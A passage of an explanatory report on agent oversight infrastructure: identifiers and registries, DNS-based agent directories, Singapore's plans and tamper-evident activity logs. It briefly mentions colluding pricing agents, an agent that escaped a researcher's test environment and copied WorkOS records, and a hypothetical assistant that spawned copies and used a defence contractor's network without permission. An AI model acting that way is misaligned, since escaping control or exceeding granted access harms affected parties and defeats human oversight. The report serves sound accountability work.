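In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can pause the agent. This suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, and doesn't require anyone to store the data. It can also compare agents, since a group of pricing agents may be colluding even if each one looks normal on its own. Activity logs help with harms that take longer to appear. If an agent screens job applicants for years, a bias may show up only when someone examines hundreds of its decisions together.

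This is much easier when a company runs the agent for its users, because all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through that company. Some users instead download a model and run the agent themselves.

| Measure | A company runs the agent for its users | The user runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company attaches it | The user has to attach it |
| Real-time monitoring | The company can check all inputs and outputs | Each outside service can check only the requests it receives |
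| Activity log | The company and the outside services can both keep one | Outside services can record their own part |

For agents that users run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they have such measures in place. Outside services could also refuse agents that have no identifier. The paper recommends further study of all these measures but does not call for their immediate adoption, because they could put privacy at risk and give power to a few companies.

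### What an identifier adds to an access token

Many agents already carry an OAuth token, which a service can trace to a user's account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that this isn't enough, because a token belongs to one service and can't link what an agent did there to what it did elsewhere. A token also can't link a sub-agent to the agent that started it. Network addresses don't solve these problems either.

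Someone could split a harmful task among five sub-agents, each using a different service. Each service would receive a valid token and a request that looks harmless. If the sub-agents' identifiers led back to the same parent, an investigator could connect the requests.

In the design Chan and colleagues described in 2025, an identifier belongs to an instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own user, memory and tools. Two instances of the same product may behave very differently, so a service may want to block only one of them. The identifier can link to a legal identity, which somebody has to verify. This makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. They mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them.

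The legal identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it, much as internet providers hold their subscribers' names and may disclose them in a criminal investigation.

### The registry proposal of August 2026

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) turned this into a more concrete design, which came out of a two-day workshop in August with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, hosted the workshop with Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who also co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

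The design uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. A pseudonymous identifier doesn't reveal the principal's name, but a third-party registry records whose agent it is. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each service gets a different identifier for the same user, so services can't match their records by comparing identifiers. Hadfield and colleagues compare their identifier to a licence plate, but it should be more private in this respect, since every camera reads the same plate.

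The registry can also hold an agent profile, which should normally contain:

- the models that the agent uses, their test results and the company that provides the agent
- the principal
- what the agent may do, and who gave it that permission
- other relevant facts, such as the agent's purpose

A service can choose to ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the agent's profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through due process of law after the agent has caused harm.

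Consider a travel company whose agent books hotel rooms:

1. The company proves its legal identity to a registry and registers the agent. The profile allows the agent to reserve up to 50 rooms at a time.
2. The registry issues an identifier that the agent will use with one particular hotel.
3. The agent asks for a single room. The hotel confirms that the identifier exists and accepts the booking.
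4. Later, the agent asks for 40 rooms for a conference. More money is at stake, so the hotel also asks what the agent may do, and the registry confirms the limit of 50 rooms.
5. The agent has chosen the wrong weekend. Nobody arrives, the payment fails and the hotel loses 8,000 dollars.
6. The hotel takes the identifier and its booking records to a court. The court orders the release of the principal's name, and the hotel claims the money from the travel company.

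The hotel now knows whom to pursue, but it still has to show that the travel company is liable. The identifier doesn't show whether the company gave the wrong date or the agent misread it. That evidence would have to come from the agent's activity log.

Tracing an agent to a responsible person also fails if someone can copy the agent's identifier, as criminals do with number plates. Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore require a cryptographic scheme. A signature like the one in Web Bot Auth could serve this purpose.

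A larger weakness is that the registry's records are only as reliable as its checks. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that people who want to avoid liability can hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. The hotel might go to court and find that the principal is a shell company with no money.

The rest of the profile needs checking too. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe how a company called TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without doing any of the checks it claimed to do. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The worst sites presumably had the most to gain from a certificate. A registry that earns a fee for each agent could easily have the same problems.

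### Copies, sub-agents and merged agents

Attaching an identifier to an agent is harder than putting a number plate on a car, which is a single object that can only be in one place at a time. An agent has no body, and even one conversation with a language model can move between computer chips in different parts of the world.

Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to trace AI agents to a responsible person. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

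Copying causes trouble even when the principal is honest. Suppose the travel company's agent makes nine copies of itself. If all ten use the same identifier, each could reserve 50 rooms, and the hotel couldn't tell which one made a mistake. If each copy has to register separately, the registry may have to process thousands of agents that finish their work before registration is complete.

Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can track an agent's ancestry and permissions, and that works for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they don't explain how it would do this. One option would be to let a registered agent issue identifiers to its own copies and sub-agents. Each new identifier would name its parent and carry a share of the parent's limit, such as five rooms.

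Merging is harder for a registry to handle. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a hypothetical AI that is one individual on Monday, divides into a thousand duplicates on Tuesday and recombines on Wednesday with all their memories, and raises the question of how many votes it should get. A registry's operators would have to decide similar questions about permissions and blame, such as whether a service should block Wednesday's agent if one of Tuesday's copies broke the rules. If the copies had worked for different principals, the operators would also have to decide which of them is responsible for what the merged agent does.

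Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal. It still works however many times an agent is copied, as long as every copy leads back to the same person. "Thick" identity separates the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can punish the right one.

They argue that the law will need both, because even a careful principal often can't predict or monitor everything an agent does. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could own property and be sued, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate. An A-corp that caused harm would lose money that its AI managers wanted for their own goals, so the managers would have a reason to share control only with AIs they could trust. Nobody has tested on real A-corps whether AIs would respond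 to incentives this way.

Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies of this kind, and a similar proposal was made in Delaware in July 2026, according to Hadfield and colleagues. But they warn that people could use such companies to shift liability onto an agent, and note that existing law can already hold people and companies responsible. The hotel needs only thin identity, because it wants its money back from the travel company and has no interest in punishing the agent.

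### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is working on practical guidance. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked industry and government, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the paper also proposed a demonstration for agents in enterprise settings, built with commercially available technology.

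The paper drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the design principles that NIST published in October, based partly on those responses. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Agents now often use shared or borrowed credentials, which can make it impossible to tell who did what. An agent's access should also be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover both consumer and enterprise uses.

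NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments" and asks for help in deciding its scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026.)

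A company that follows these principles should be able to trace its own agents to a responsible person. An outsider such as the hotel would still need a way to find out who that person is from the company or a registry.

### Operators who don't register

A criminal can run a downloaded model on his own computer and never register it. An agent that breaks into a system also has no reason to identify itself. Even honest users have little incentive to register voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses an agent risks liability and so, other things being equal, would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. They conclude that voluntary adoption will not be enough.

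Supporters reply that agents need things from other people. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. A large criminal operation would probably need money and computing power, so checks by a few kinds of business could do more good than requiring identification everywhere. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested prioritising identification for dangerous services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and for business uses over personal ones.

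This reply works best when the business that checks the agent would also suffer the loss. The hotel has a good reason to check an agent that wants 40 rooms. A cloud company has less reason to check an agent that rents its chips and then attacks a hospital, because the hospital suffers most of the harm and the cloud company loses money when it turns customers away. Hadfield and colleagues leave verification optional and say that their design could start without new legislation. Optional checks may be enough for the hotel, but the cloud company probably needs a legal duty, like the one banks have to verify their customers' identities.

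Strict checks can also push agents elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary banking could turn to cryptocurrency, which has no identity layer and makes payments hard to reverse. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly authorises it. This training could restrain an agent that goes wrong by itself, but a criminal could retrain a downloaded model to use cryptocurrency.

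A business that refuses unidentified agents also has to recognise them, but they can pass for people or ordinary software. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that it may be infeasible to extend agent identifiers to all traditional programs, which have none. Their 2024 paper suggests requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions. People would then have to prove that they aren't agents, a burden that Hadfield and colleagues also want to keep low.

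Such refusals can also favour large companies, as can happen when websites admit only approved agents. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that users might have to choose a certified company even if its agents keep excessive records or work badly in the user's language. As a remedy, they point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. A similar body could let people who run their own agents obtain identifiers cheaply.

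Let's Encrypt, however, checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. A registry that promises to lead a court to a responsible person has to check that person's legal identity, which costs more and is harder to automate. If the registry skips this check to keep its price down, the identifier may lead to a false name.

### What identifiers reveal about users

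Registration also creates risks for people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan (2026) raised this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* in December, after the internet standards body's IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions could show that she needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

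No single company in that transaction needs to know all of this. Flanagan worries that identifiers, or the information that agents exchange to establish trust, could let different services combine what they know about one person. She also argues that a service may not need an identity, because it can often check that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it.

Hadfield and colleagues designed their proposal with this problem in mind. Services would see a pseudonym, ask only for the information the transaction requires, and learn the principal's name through a legal process if something goes wrong. The proposal would also have registries collect little data and follow clear rules about who may use it.

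These protections help, but services can still recognise a user in other ways. Two services with different identifiers for the same agent can match an email address, a payment card or a delivery address. The travel company's agent will probably have to give the hotel at least one of these. An unusual agent profile could also identify its user, particularly if it describes the agent's purpose, the kind of information that concerns Flanagan.

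The registry can learn even more if every service contacts it to check an identifier, because it can then see which services each agent has used and when. It could avoid this by giving the agent a signed statement that services can check themselves, but a service might then accept an agent whose registration the registry had already withdrawn.

Pairwise identifiers also take away one of the main benefits Chan and colleagues hoped for in 2025, the ability to connect an agent's actions across several services. If five services each see a different identifier, none of them can tell that five harmless-looking requests belong to the same harmful task. Only the registry could connect them, and only if services reported their suspicions to it and it had permission to search its records.

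A registry that can link agents to the people responsible for them would be valuable to thieves and to governments that want to watch their critics. The 2025 paper warns that a leak could show attackers which agents are worth targeting, and that the loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. The 2024 paper proposes giving investigators only the information they need, and suggests that a third party could approve requests to identify a user. Hadfield and colleagues would require due process, but don't specify how strong the evidence has to be or which country's courts could order a registry to name a principal abroad.

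## Directories and routes for agents: Singapore and the domain name system

A hotel that wants to check a travel company's agent has to know which registry to ask. If the hotel uses its own agent to take bookings, the travel company's agent first has to find the hotel agent's address. Several companies want to solve both problems with the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Almost every program that uses the internet already relies on DNS, so agents could use it without a new worldwide system. Singapore's government is exploring the idea with four technology companies.

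### How a DNS lookup works

No single computer holds the whole directory. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* describes a hierarchy of root servers, servers for endings such as .com, and servers for individual domains. A browser that needs the address of example.com gets it in five steps:

1. The browser asks a resolver, a server that carries out lookups. The user's internet provider or employer usually runs it.
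2. The resolver asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com.
3. A .com server refers it to the servers for example.com, which the domain's owner runs or rents.
4. One of those servers sends back a record with the network address.
5. The resolver passes the address to the browser and keeps a copy for a limited time.

Most lookups stop at the first step because the resolver already has a copy of the answer. Williams (2026), who works for the DNS company Infoblox, puts the share at more than 90%.

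A forged record could send the browser to a criminal's server. DNSSEC, an extension of DNS, lets the resolver detect forgeries. The owner of example.com signs its records with a private key. The .com servers hold and sign a fingerprint of the matching public key, and the root does the same for .com. The resolver already has the root's public key, so it can check every signature from the root down to the record.

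This chain of trust shows that the record came unaltered from whoever controls example.com, but not that the record's contents are true. The chain works only for domains whose owners have turned on DNSSEC, and many haven't.

### Finding a hotel's booking agent

DNS-AID, a design from Infoblox, uses existing types of DNS records to describe agents. According to Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*, each agent gets a name such as `_chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com`. That name would belong to a chatbot at example.com that other programs reach through MCP.

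Suppose that the hotel owns example.com, and that it also uses DNSid, a rival design that identifies who is responsible for an agent. The travel company's agent could then learn the following:

| What it needs to know | Where it finds the answer | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The booking agent's name | DNS-AID's naming pattern | `_booking._mcp._agents.example.com` |
| Its address | An SVCB record, which describes how to reach a service | The server agents.example.com, port 443 |
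| Its abilities | A document that the SVCB record points to | It quotes prices and reserves rooms |
| Whether the server is genuine | A TLSA record, which holds a fingerprint of the server's certificate or key | The fingerprint matches |
| Its owner | A signed text record under the label `_dnsid` | The company that runs the hotel |

The resolver checks the signatures on the records. The travel company's software then connects to the server, compares the fingerprint and requests a room.

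If a customer supplied the hotel's web address, this lookup leads reliably to the hotel's agent. It is less useful if the travel agent found the domain through a search, because a fraudster can register a similar name for a few dollars and give its records valid signatures.

The hotel also can't tell from the lookup who is calling. The travel agent has to sign its request to identify itself, as in Web Bot Auth.

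DNS-AID also supports searching for agents by ability and crawling a domain's index of agents. The index would help customers, but would also give attackers a list of possible targets.

### Singapore's debate about a national registry

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether DNS can identify agents across platforms. In October 2026, the four companies presented Chain of Trust, a design they had developed with IMDA. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that the design verifies agents' identities during transactions between independent platforms. A demonstration by cooperating companies can show that the parts work together, but it is a poor test of what happens when a participant lies.

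On 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed that the government consider going further, with an open registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* compares the registry to Singpass, which Singaporeans use to prove their identity online. Tin also called for "biometric passporting" of agents and for open standards that could connect the registry with those of other countries. An agent has no face or fingerprints, so its passport would have to rely on something else that is hard to copy, such as a private key.

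Jasmin Lau, the senior minister of state for digital development, neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. She told Parliament that the government would find out with industry what works, build on existing infrastructure and international standards, and "step in with common standards or infrastructure where there are gaps". What the government learns will help it decide whether Singapore needs a national registry.

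A registry like the one Tin wants could use Singapore's existing Singpass (for people) and Corppass (for organisations) to connect an agent to an identity that the state has checked. DNS can't do this, and owning a domain usually proves much less. But a shop in Singapore will also receive agents from abroad, whose owners may have neither Singpass nor Corppass. Tin's plan to connect national registries would help only once other countries had built theirs.

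Recording what an agent may do is also harder than recording whose it is, because some permissions change quickly. A limit of 50 rooms per booking might stay the same for months, but permission to book a particular room for one customer lasts a few minutes. Lau treated checking an agent's authority before a transaction as a separate problem from identifying the agent. She mentioned Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell legitimate agents from malicious bots, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which is for payments that agents start on a user's behalf.

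The government's own registry is further along. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is building it to track the agents of about 150,000 public officers, including who owns each agent and what it does. According to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026), the registry is part of a larger system that can stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government. Some officers were testing that system in June. GovTech is also developing GovHarness, a shared platform for building and monitoring agents, which should turn the principles of Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agents (MDDI, 2026) into technical requirements.

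GovTech has an easier task than a national registry would, because it knows the officers, supplies much of their software and can require them to register their agents. A national registry would have none of these advantages in dealing with a foreign company or a criminal.

### Five rival designs

The companies working with IMDA back some of the competing DNS designs, but not all of them. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describe who is behind each:

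| Design | What it records | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| DNSid | A lasting identity for an agent, and who is responsible for it | Innovation Labs, part of the domain company Identity Digital until it became a separate company, Known, in September 2026 |
| Agent Name Service (ANS) | An agent's name, version, operator and permissions, and changes to its code | The Linux Foundation, with GoDaddy and other companies |
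| DNS-AID | An agent's address, protocol and abilities | Infoblox, with GoDaddy, as a Linux Foundation project |
| Verisign's two record types | AIDISCA holds an agent's protocol, abilities, address and key data. AIINDEX lists the names that have such records. | Verisign, which runs .com |
| Groundmark | An agent's public key, with an outside service to confirm who operates it | Elliot Noss, former head of the domain company Tucows, and Mark Jeftovic |

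DNS-AID and Verisign's proposal mainly help a program find an agent. DNS-AID has a practical advantage because it needs no new record types, so a company can use it on many existing DNS servers. The other three designs deal more with who is responsible. Infoblox (2026) and GoDaddy describe DNS-AID and ANS as complementary, and a company could reasonably use DNS-AID to find an agent and ANS to check it.

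**DNSid.** DNSid should let an investigator trace who was responsible for an agent even after its domain was sold or its key was replaced. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined the project's advisory council in July 2026. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to know what authority agents have, where they got it and who is accountable, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. Innovation Labs said it would not hold the registration data, which should make the design more acceptable to competitors. Somebody still has to check that the named owner is real.

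**Groundmark** gives that job to identity services, which must disclose how they check an operator. A shop could then trust a service that inspects company records more than one that only sends a confirmation email. Groundmark needs no central registry, but each shop has to decide which services to trust.

**ANS** is the most ambitious of the five. Huang, Narajala and colleagues published the first draft, *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, in 2025, and a newer one has since replaced it. ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026 with eleven named backers, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. It combines certificates with a public log that nobody can edit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*. The software is still immature. CircleID reports that the Cloud Security Alliance reviewed the sample version in June and found that it used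 mock cryptography for demonstration.

In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues that ANS would let customers verify who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed. Sine imagines a company that uses an agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products.

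ANS would detect this only if the sale appeared in the log. A supplier that bought the whole company behind the agent could leave the registered operator unchanged. The supplier might also influence the recommendations through the agent's instructions or data, and the software would still match the registered version. Sine doesn't explain how ANS would detect either.

### Networks that choose which agent gets a request

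With a directory, the caller picks an agent and contacts it directly. *Agentic Intent Network (AIN)* (Feng, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the network picks the agent. The paper starts from the problem of connecting agents in pairs. If every agent has to work with every other, *N* agents need up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2 separate arrangements, or 499,500 for 1,000 agents.

AIN would replace these arrangements with shared routers:

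1. Each agent announces what it can do, using a standard code for each type of task.
2. The routers pass these announcements on and build tables that list the best candidates for each code.
3. An agent that needs a hotel room sends a request marked with the code for hotel bookings.
4. Each router looks up the code, chooses the next stop from its table and forwards the request.
5. The agent that finally accepts the request does the work and sends the result back to the sender.

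The pairwise comparison probably overstates the need for such a network. Any browser can open almost any website without a separate arrangement, because both follow the same protocols and the browser can look up the address. Agents that share a protocol and a directory could get much of the same benefit. Feng replies that common protocols make each connection easier, but that every pair still has something to maintain.

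AIN's routers would have much more control than a directory. Their operator could drop a company's requests or send every hotel booking to one chain. The routers would not read a request's contents, so they couldn't check the size of a refund as a tool gateway can. Feng warns that a malicious agent could attract requests by announcing abilities it doesn't have, and that false announcements could corrupt the routing tables. The draft suggests authenticating announcements but leaves detailed work on these threats until late in the research.

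CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, proposes an overlay network in which the caller chooses which agent to contact. In *Architecture for Agentic Overlay Networks*, Xu, Li and Zhu (2026) describe registries that admit agents and discovery services that return a ranked list of suitable ones. The caller picks one, checks its credentials and contacts it directly. The registries have to distinguish abilities they have verified from those an agent merely claims. Registrations should also expire unless the agent renews them, which would remove agents that no longer exist.

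Management nodes decide which registries and discovery services may take part, and publish lists of withdrawn credentials. The draft says that choosing an agent or forwarding a request must not require these nodes. Their operators would still have considerable power, since they could exclude a discovery service. A discovery service could also steer business through its rankings, because many callers will probably take the first result.

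Both proposals are individual drafts and have no official status as standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Feng's draft was due to expire on 19 October 2026, and the one from CAICT on 9 November.

### The IETF's DAWN group

The IETF has made more progress on the narrower problem of finding agents. On 21 July 2026, it held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group called DAWN. Hayes reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that participants reviewed a charter but did not adopt it. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), security engineer Eric Rescorla complained that the group had "no plan to solve anything difficult" and would solve a "really easy" problem that seemed to fit DNS.

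The IETF revised the charter in August and had approved it by 22 October, so DAWN is now an active working group. Its name, originally short for "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities", now stands for "Discovery of Agents With Names". According to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the group will work on how a program can discover an agent's public properties before choosing or calling it. This is close to what DNS-AID and Verisign propose. Discovering those properties doesn't settle who is responsible for an agent, which is probably the harder problem. None of the five designs is an IETF standard yet.

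### What a directory can stop

The hotel can remove its booking agent from the directory by deleting the agent's record, or the company that runs .com can suspend the hotel's whole domain, although that would also take down its website and email. Resolvers that saved a copy of the record will keep giving out the old address until the copy expires. The agent keeps running, with all its credentials, and anyone who knows its network address can still contact it.

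A resolver can also refuse to look up a name. Siew (2026), in *In new national strategy, Singapore seeks to proactively block cyber threats*, reports that Singapore is setting up a protective DNS service to keep users away from malware and phishing sites. Such a service could also refuse to look up harmful agents' names. Williams argues that blocking a name here has the advantage of acting before the request reaches the other party's application. But a program can use a different resolver or connect straight to a network address, unless its operator blocks this where traffic leaves the network.

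The traffic that follows a lookup does not pass through the directory or the resolver. A resolver's log may show that the travel agent looked up the hotel at nine o'clock, but not how many rooms it booked. Williams (2026), in *AI Trust & Governance With DNS*, accepts that discovery is separate from "negotiation, execution, governance, or control".

An agent that never looks anything up leaves no trace in the directory. On 30 October 2026, an AI agent that had got out of a researcher's test environment copied records in bulk from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only when the researcher came forward. CircleID presents this as the gap that ANS and DNSid are meant to fill, but they would have helped only if the sales tool had refused visitors without a verified name.

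### Who would profit from the directory

If many services did refuse unnamed agents, whoever ran the directory could shut an agent out of much of the internet. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warns that whoever controls discovery decides which agents others can see. It compares three alternatives to DNS: a platform's own directory, which covers only the agents on that platform; a central registry, which can lock customers in; and a directory inside telephone networks, which can give control to network operators and sometimes to governments. The Center prefers DNS because the organisation that operates an agent would own the agent's name, and it mentions DNS-AID in particular.

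The domain industry has a commercial interest in the same conclusion. GoDaddy sells domain names, Verisign earns a fee on every .com name, and Identity Digital says it operates more than 34 million domains. The extra income from names may be modest, since a company can put any number of agents under a domain it already owns. Selling certificates, identity checks and monitoring could bring in more.

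These companies also know DNS better than almost anyone, so IMDA has good reason to work with them. But GoDaddy and Infoblox each back a design that depends on DNS, and Cloudflare supports ANS. Domain Brief notes that many other proposals don't use DNS to find or identify agents. IMDA would need to test some of those too to tell whether DNS is the best choice.

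## Recording what agents do: activity logs and the EU AI Act

When the travel company's agent booked 40 rooms for the wrong weekend, the hotel could use a registry to trace the agent to the company, but not to find out how the mistake happened. That requires an activity log, a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The log will settle the dispute only if it holds the right details and nobody has altered them.

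### A five-line log

Suppose the travel company's agent, A, reads the request and starts a sub-agent, B, to make the booking. Each line of the log records the time, the agent instance, its parent agent, the tool and its inputs, the decision of the company's tool gateway, and the result. All five lines also list the travel company as the principal.

| Time | Agent | Parent | Tool and inputs | Policy decision | Result |
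|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | A | None | Read request 17 | Allowed | "40 rooms, 12–13 June" |
| 9:00:05 | A | None | Start a sub-agent: "Book 40 rooms, 19–20 June" | Allowed | Sub-agent started |
| 9:00:09 | B | A | Search: 40 rooms, 19–20 June | Allowed | Rooms available |
| 9:00:14 | B | A | Book: 40 rooms, 19–20 June | Allowed, since the limit is 50 | Booking confirmed |
| 9:00:20 | A | None | Email the company: "Rooms booked" | Allowed | Sent |

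The company asked for the right weekend, and A changed the dates when it gave B the task. B followed its instructions.

Without the parent field, the log would still show that B booked the rooms, but not which agent told it to. That hardly matters if the company runs only one agent, but if it runs hundreds and several start sub-agents in the same second, an investigator would have to guess which one started B by matching timestamps.

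Recording a policy decision only as "allowed" leaves out too much, because policies change. If the company cut the limit to 30 rooms the next day, the 40-room booking would look like a gateway failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording the policy version and the permissions in force at the time of the decision. It also recommends recording where the agent's inputs came from, which would help an investigator find a prompt injection.

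The log should also show whether A was allowed to pass its booking limit on to B. A World Bank specialist quoted in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* wants every grant of authority to record who gave it, who received it, which acts it covers, how long it lasts, and whether the recipient may delegate it further.

### What each party can record

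The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. The hotel provides the tool, and a network operator carries the traffic between them. Each could keep its own log of the booking.

| Who keeps the log | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | The original request, the text going into and out of the model, each tool call, and the start of B | What the hotel's system did with the booking |
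| The tool provider | The booking as it arrived, the credential that came with it, and the outcome | The original request, and A's part in the booking unless B's message mentions it |
| The network operator | When B contacted the hotel, and how much data went each way | The dates and number of rooms, if the traffic is encrypted |

Only the deployer's log can show where the dates changed, but the deployer has the most to gain from editing it. The hotel's log is independent evidence of what B asked for. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that services record each request as they observed it, rather than as the agent reported it. If the company and the hotel both recorded 19 June, neither can easily claim that the other invented the date.

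A deployer may also lack the log of its agent's steps, because a supplier that hosts the agent holds that log, as an executive of the security company Mitiga notes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The deployer still has the logs of its own databases, code hosts and login systems. The executive also objects that incident guidance from three US agencies names four places to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but leaves out access tokens and accounts. His company sells security services, but the gap matters because an agent with a valid token can do damage that looks normal on the network.

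### How chained hashes expose changes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing even one character of the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same one. To chain a log, the software computes each line's fingerprint from the line itself and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(line *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *h*ₙ is the fingerprint of line *n*, and H is the hash function. The log stores every fingerprint next to its line.

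Suppose someone at the travel company changes the second line to "12–13 June" to blame the sub-agent. The line no longer matches its stored fingerprint, *h*₂. If the forger also replaces *h*₂, the third line stops matching, because its fingerprint was computed from the old *h*₂. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every fingerprint from the second line to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole file can do that, and the result will look consistent. The chain is therefore useful only if an outsider holds a recent fingerprint. Once the hotel or an auditor has a copy of *h*₅, no altered version of the five lines will match it. The company can still rewrite anything it logged after its last deposit, which is up to an hour of entries if it deposits a fingerprint every hour.

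Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that companies register important records with a transparency log, a list that can only grow. The log returns a signed receipt for each entry, which proves that the record existed in that form when the company registered it. For stronger protection, a company can register its records with several logs and compare them.

A hash can't show that the software wrote a false line or left a line out. The draft therefore also allows for attestation, which is signed evidence of which software made the record and how it was configured at the time. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that, even with both, the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

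### Delegation across organisations

Agents' actions become harder to trace with each additional organisation involved. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Each of the three companies may have a good log, but she can't tell which agent ignored her request unless the logs can be joined.

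Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort such cases by who can make the rules. They wrote the framework at Australia's Gradient Institute, with government funding, and published it in August. It has three tiers:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent, so it can impose one log format on all of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations work under shared rules, such as those of a marketplace, which could require each of them to keep compatible logs.
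- **Open environments.** Agents meet strangers on the internet, and nobody can require the other side to log anything.

The flight booking belongs in the open tier unless the three companies have agreed on rules. A company can also enter that tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that customers may be using agents to access a service built for humans.

They treat logging as a foundation for other controls, but warn that when several agents share a task, there may be no single record of everything that happened. Some failures result from the way agents respond to each other rather than from any one agent, so a court may not be able to decide whom to blame even with a complete log.

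Two of their recommendations would have helped the travel company. The first is that agents should hand over tasks as structured forms rather than free text. With a separate field for dates, ordinary software could have compared A's instructions with request 17 before B booked anything. The second is to log what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. That could help explain why A changed the dates, although a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

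Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a way to join logs without a central observer. Each request carries an identifier for the whole task, another for the event that led to it, and the chain of people and agents on whose behalf it is made. In their sample records, an agent adds an event to a user's calendar at 10:00. A minute later, it gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30. The record of that permission points to the record of the calendar change, which points to the user's original request. Other records track changes in authority, such as a user letting an agent edit a calendar it could previously only read. An auditor can replay these records to find out what the agent was allowed to do at any given time.

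### The AUDIT session

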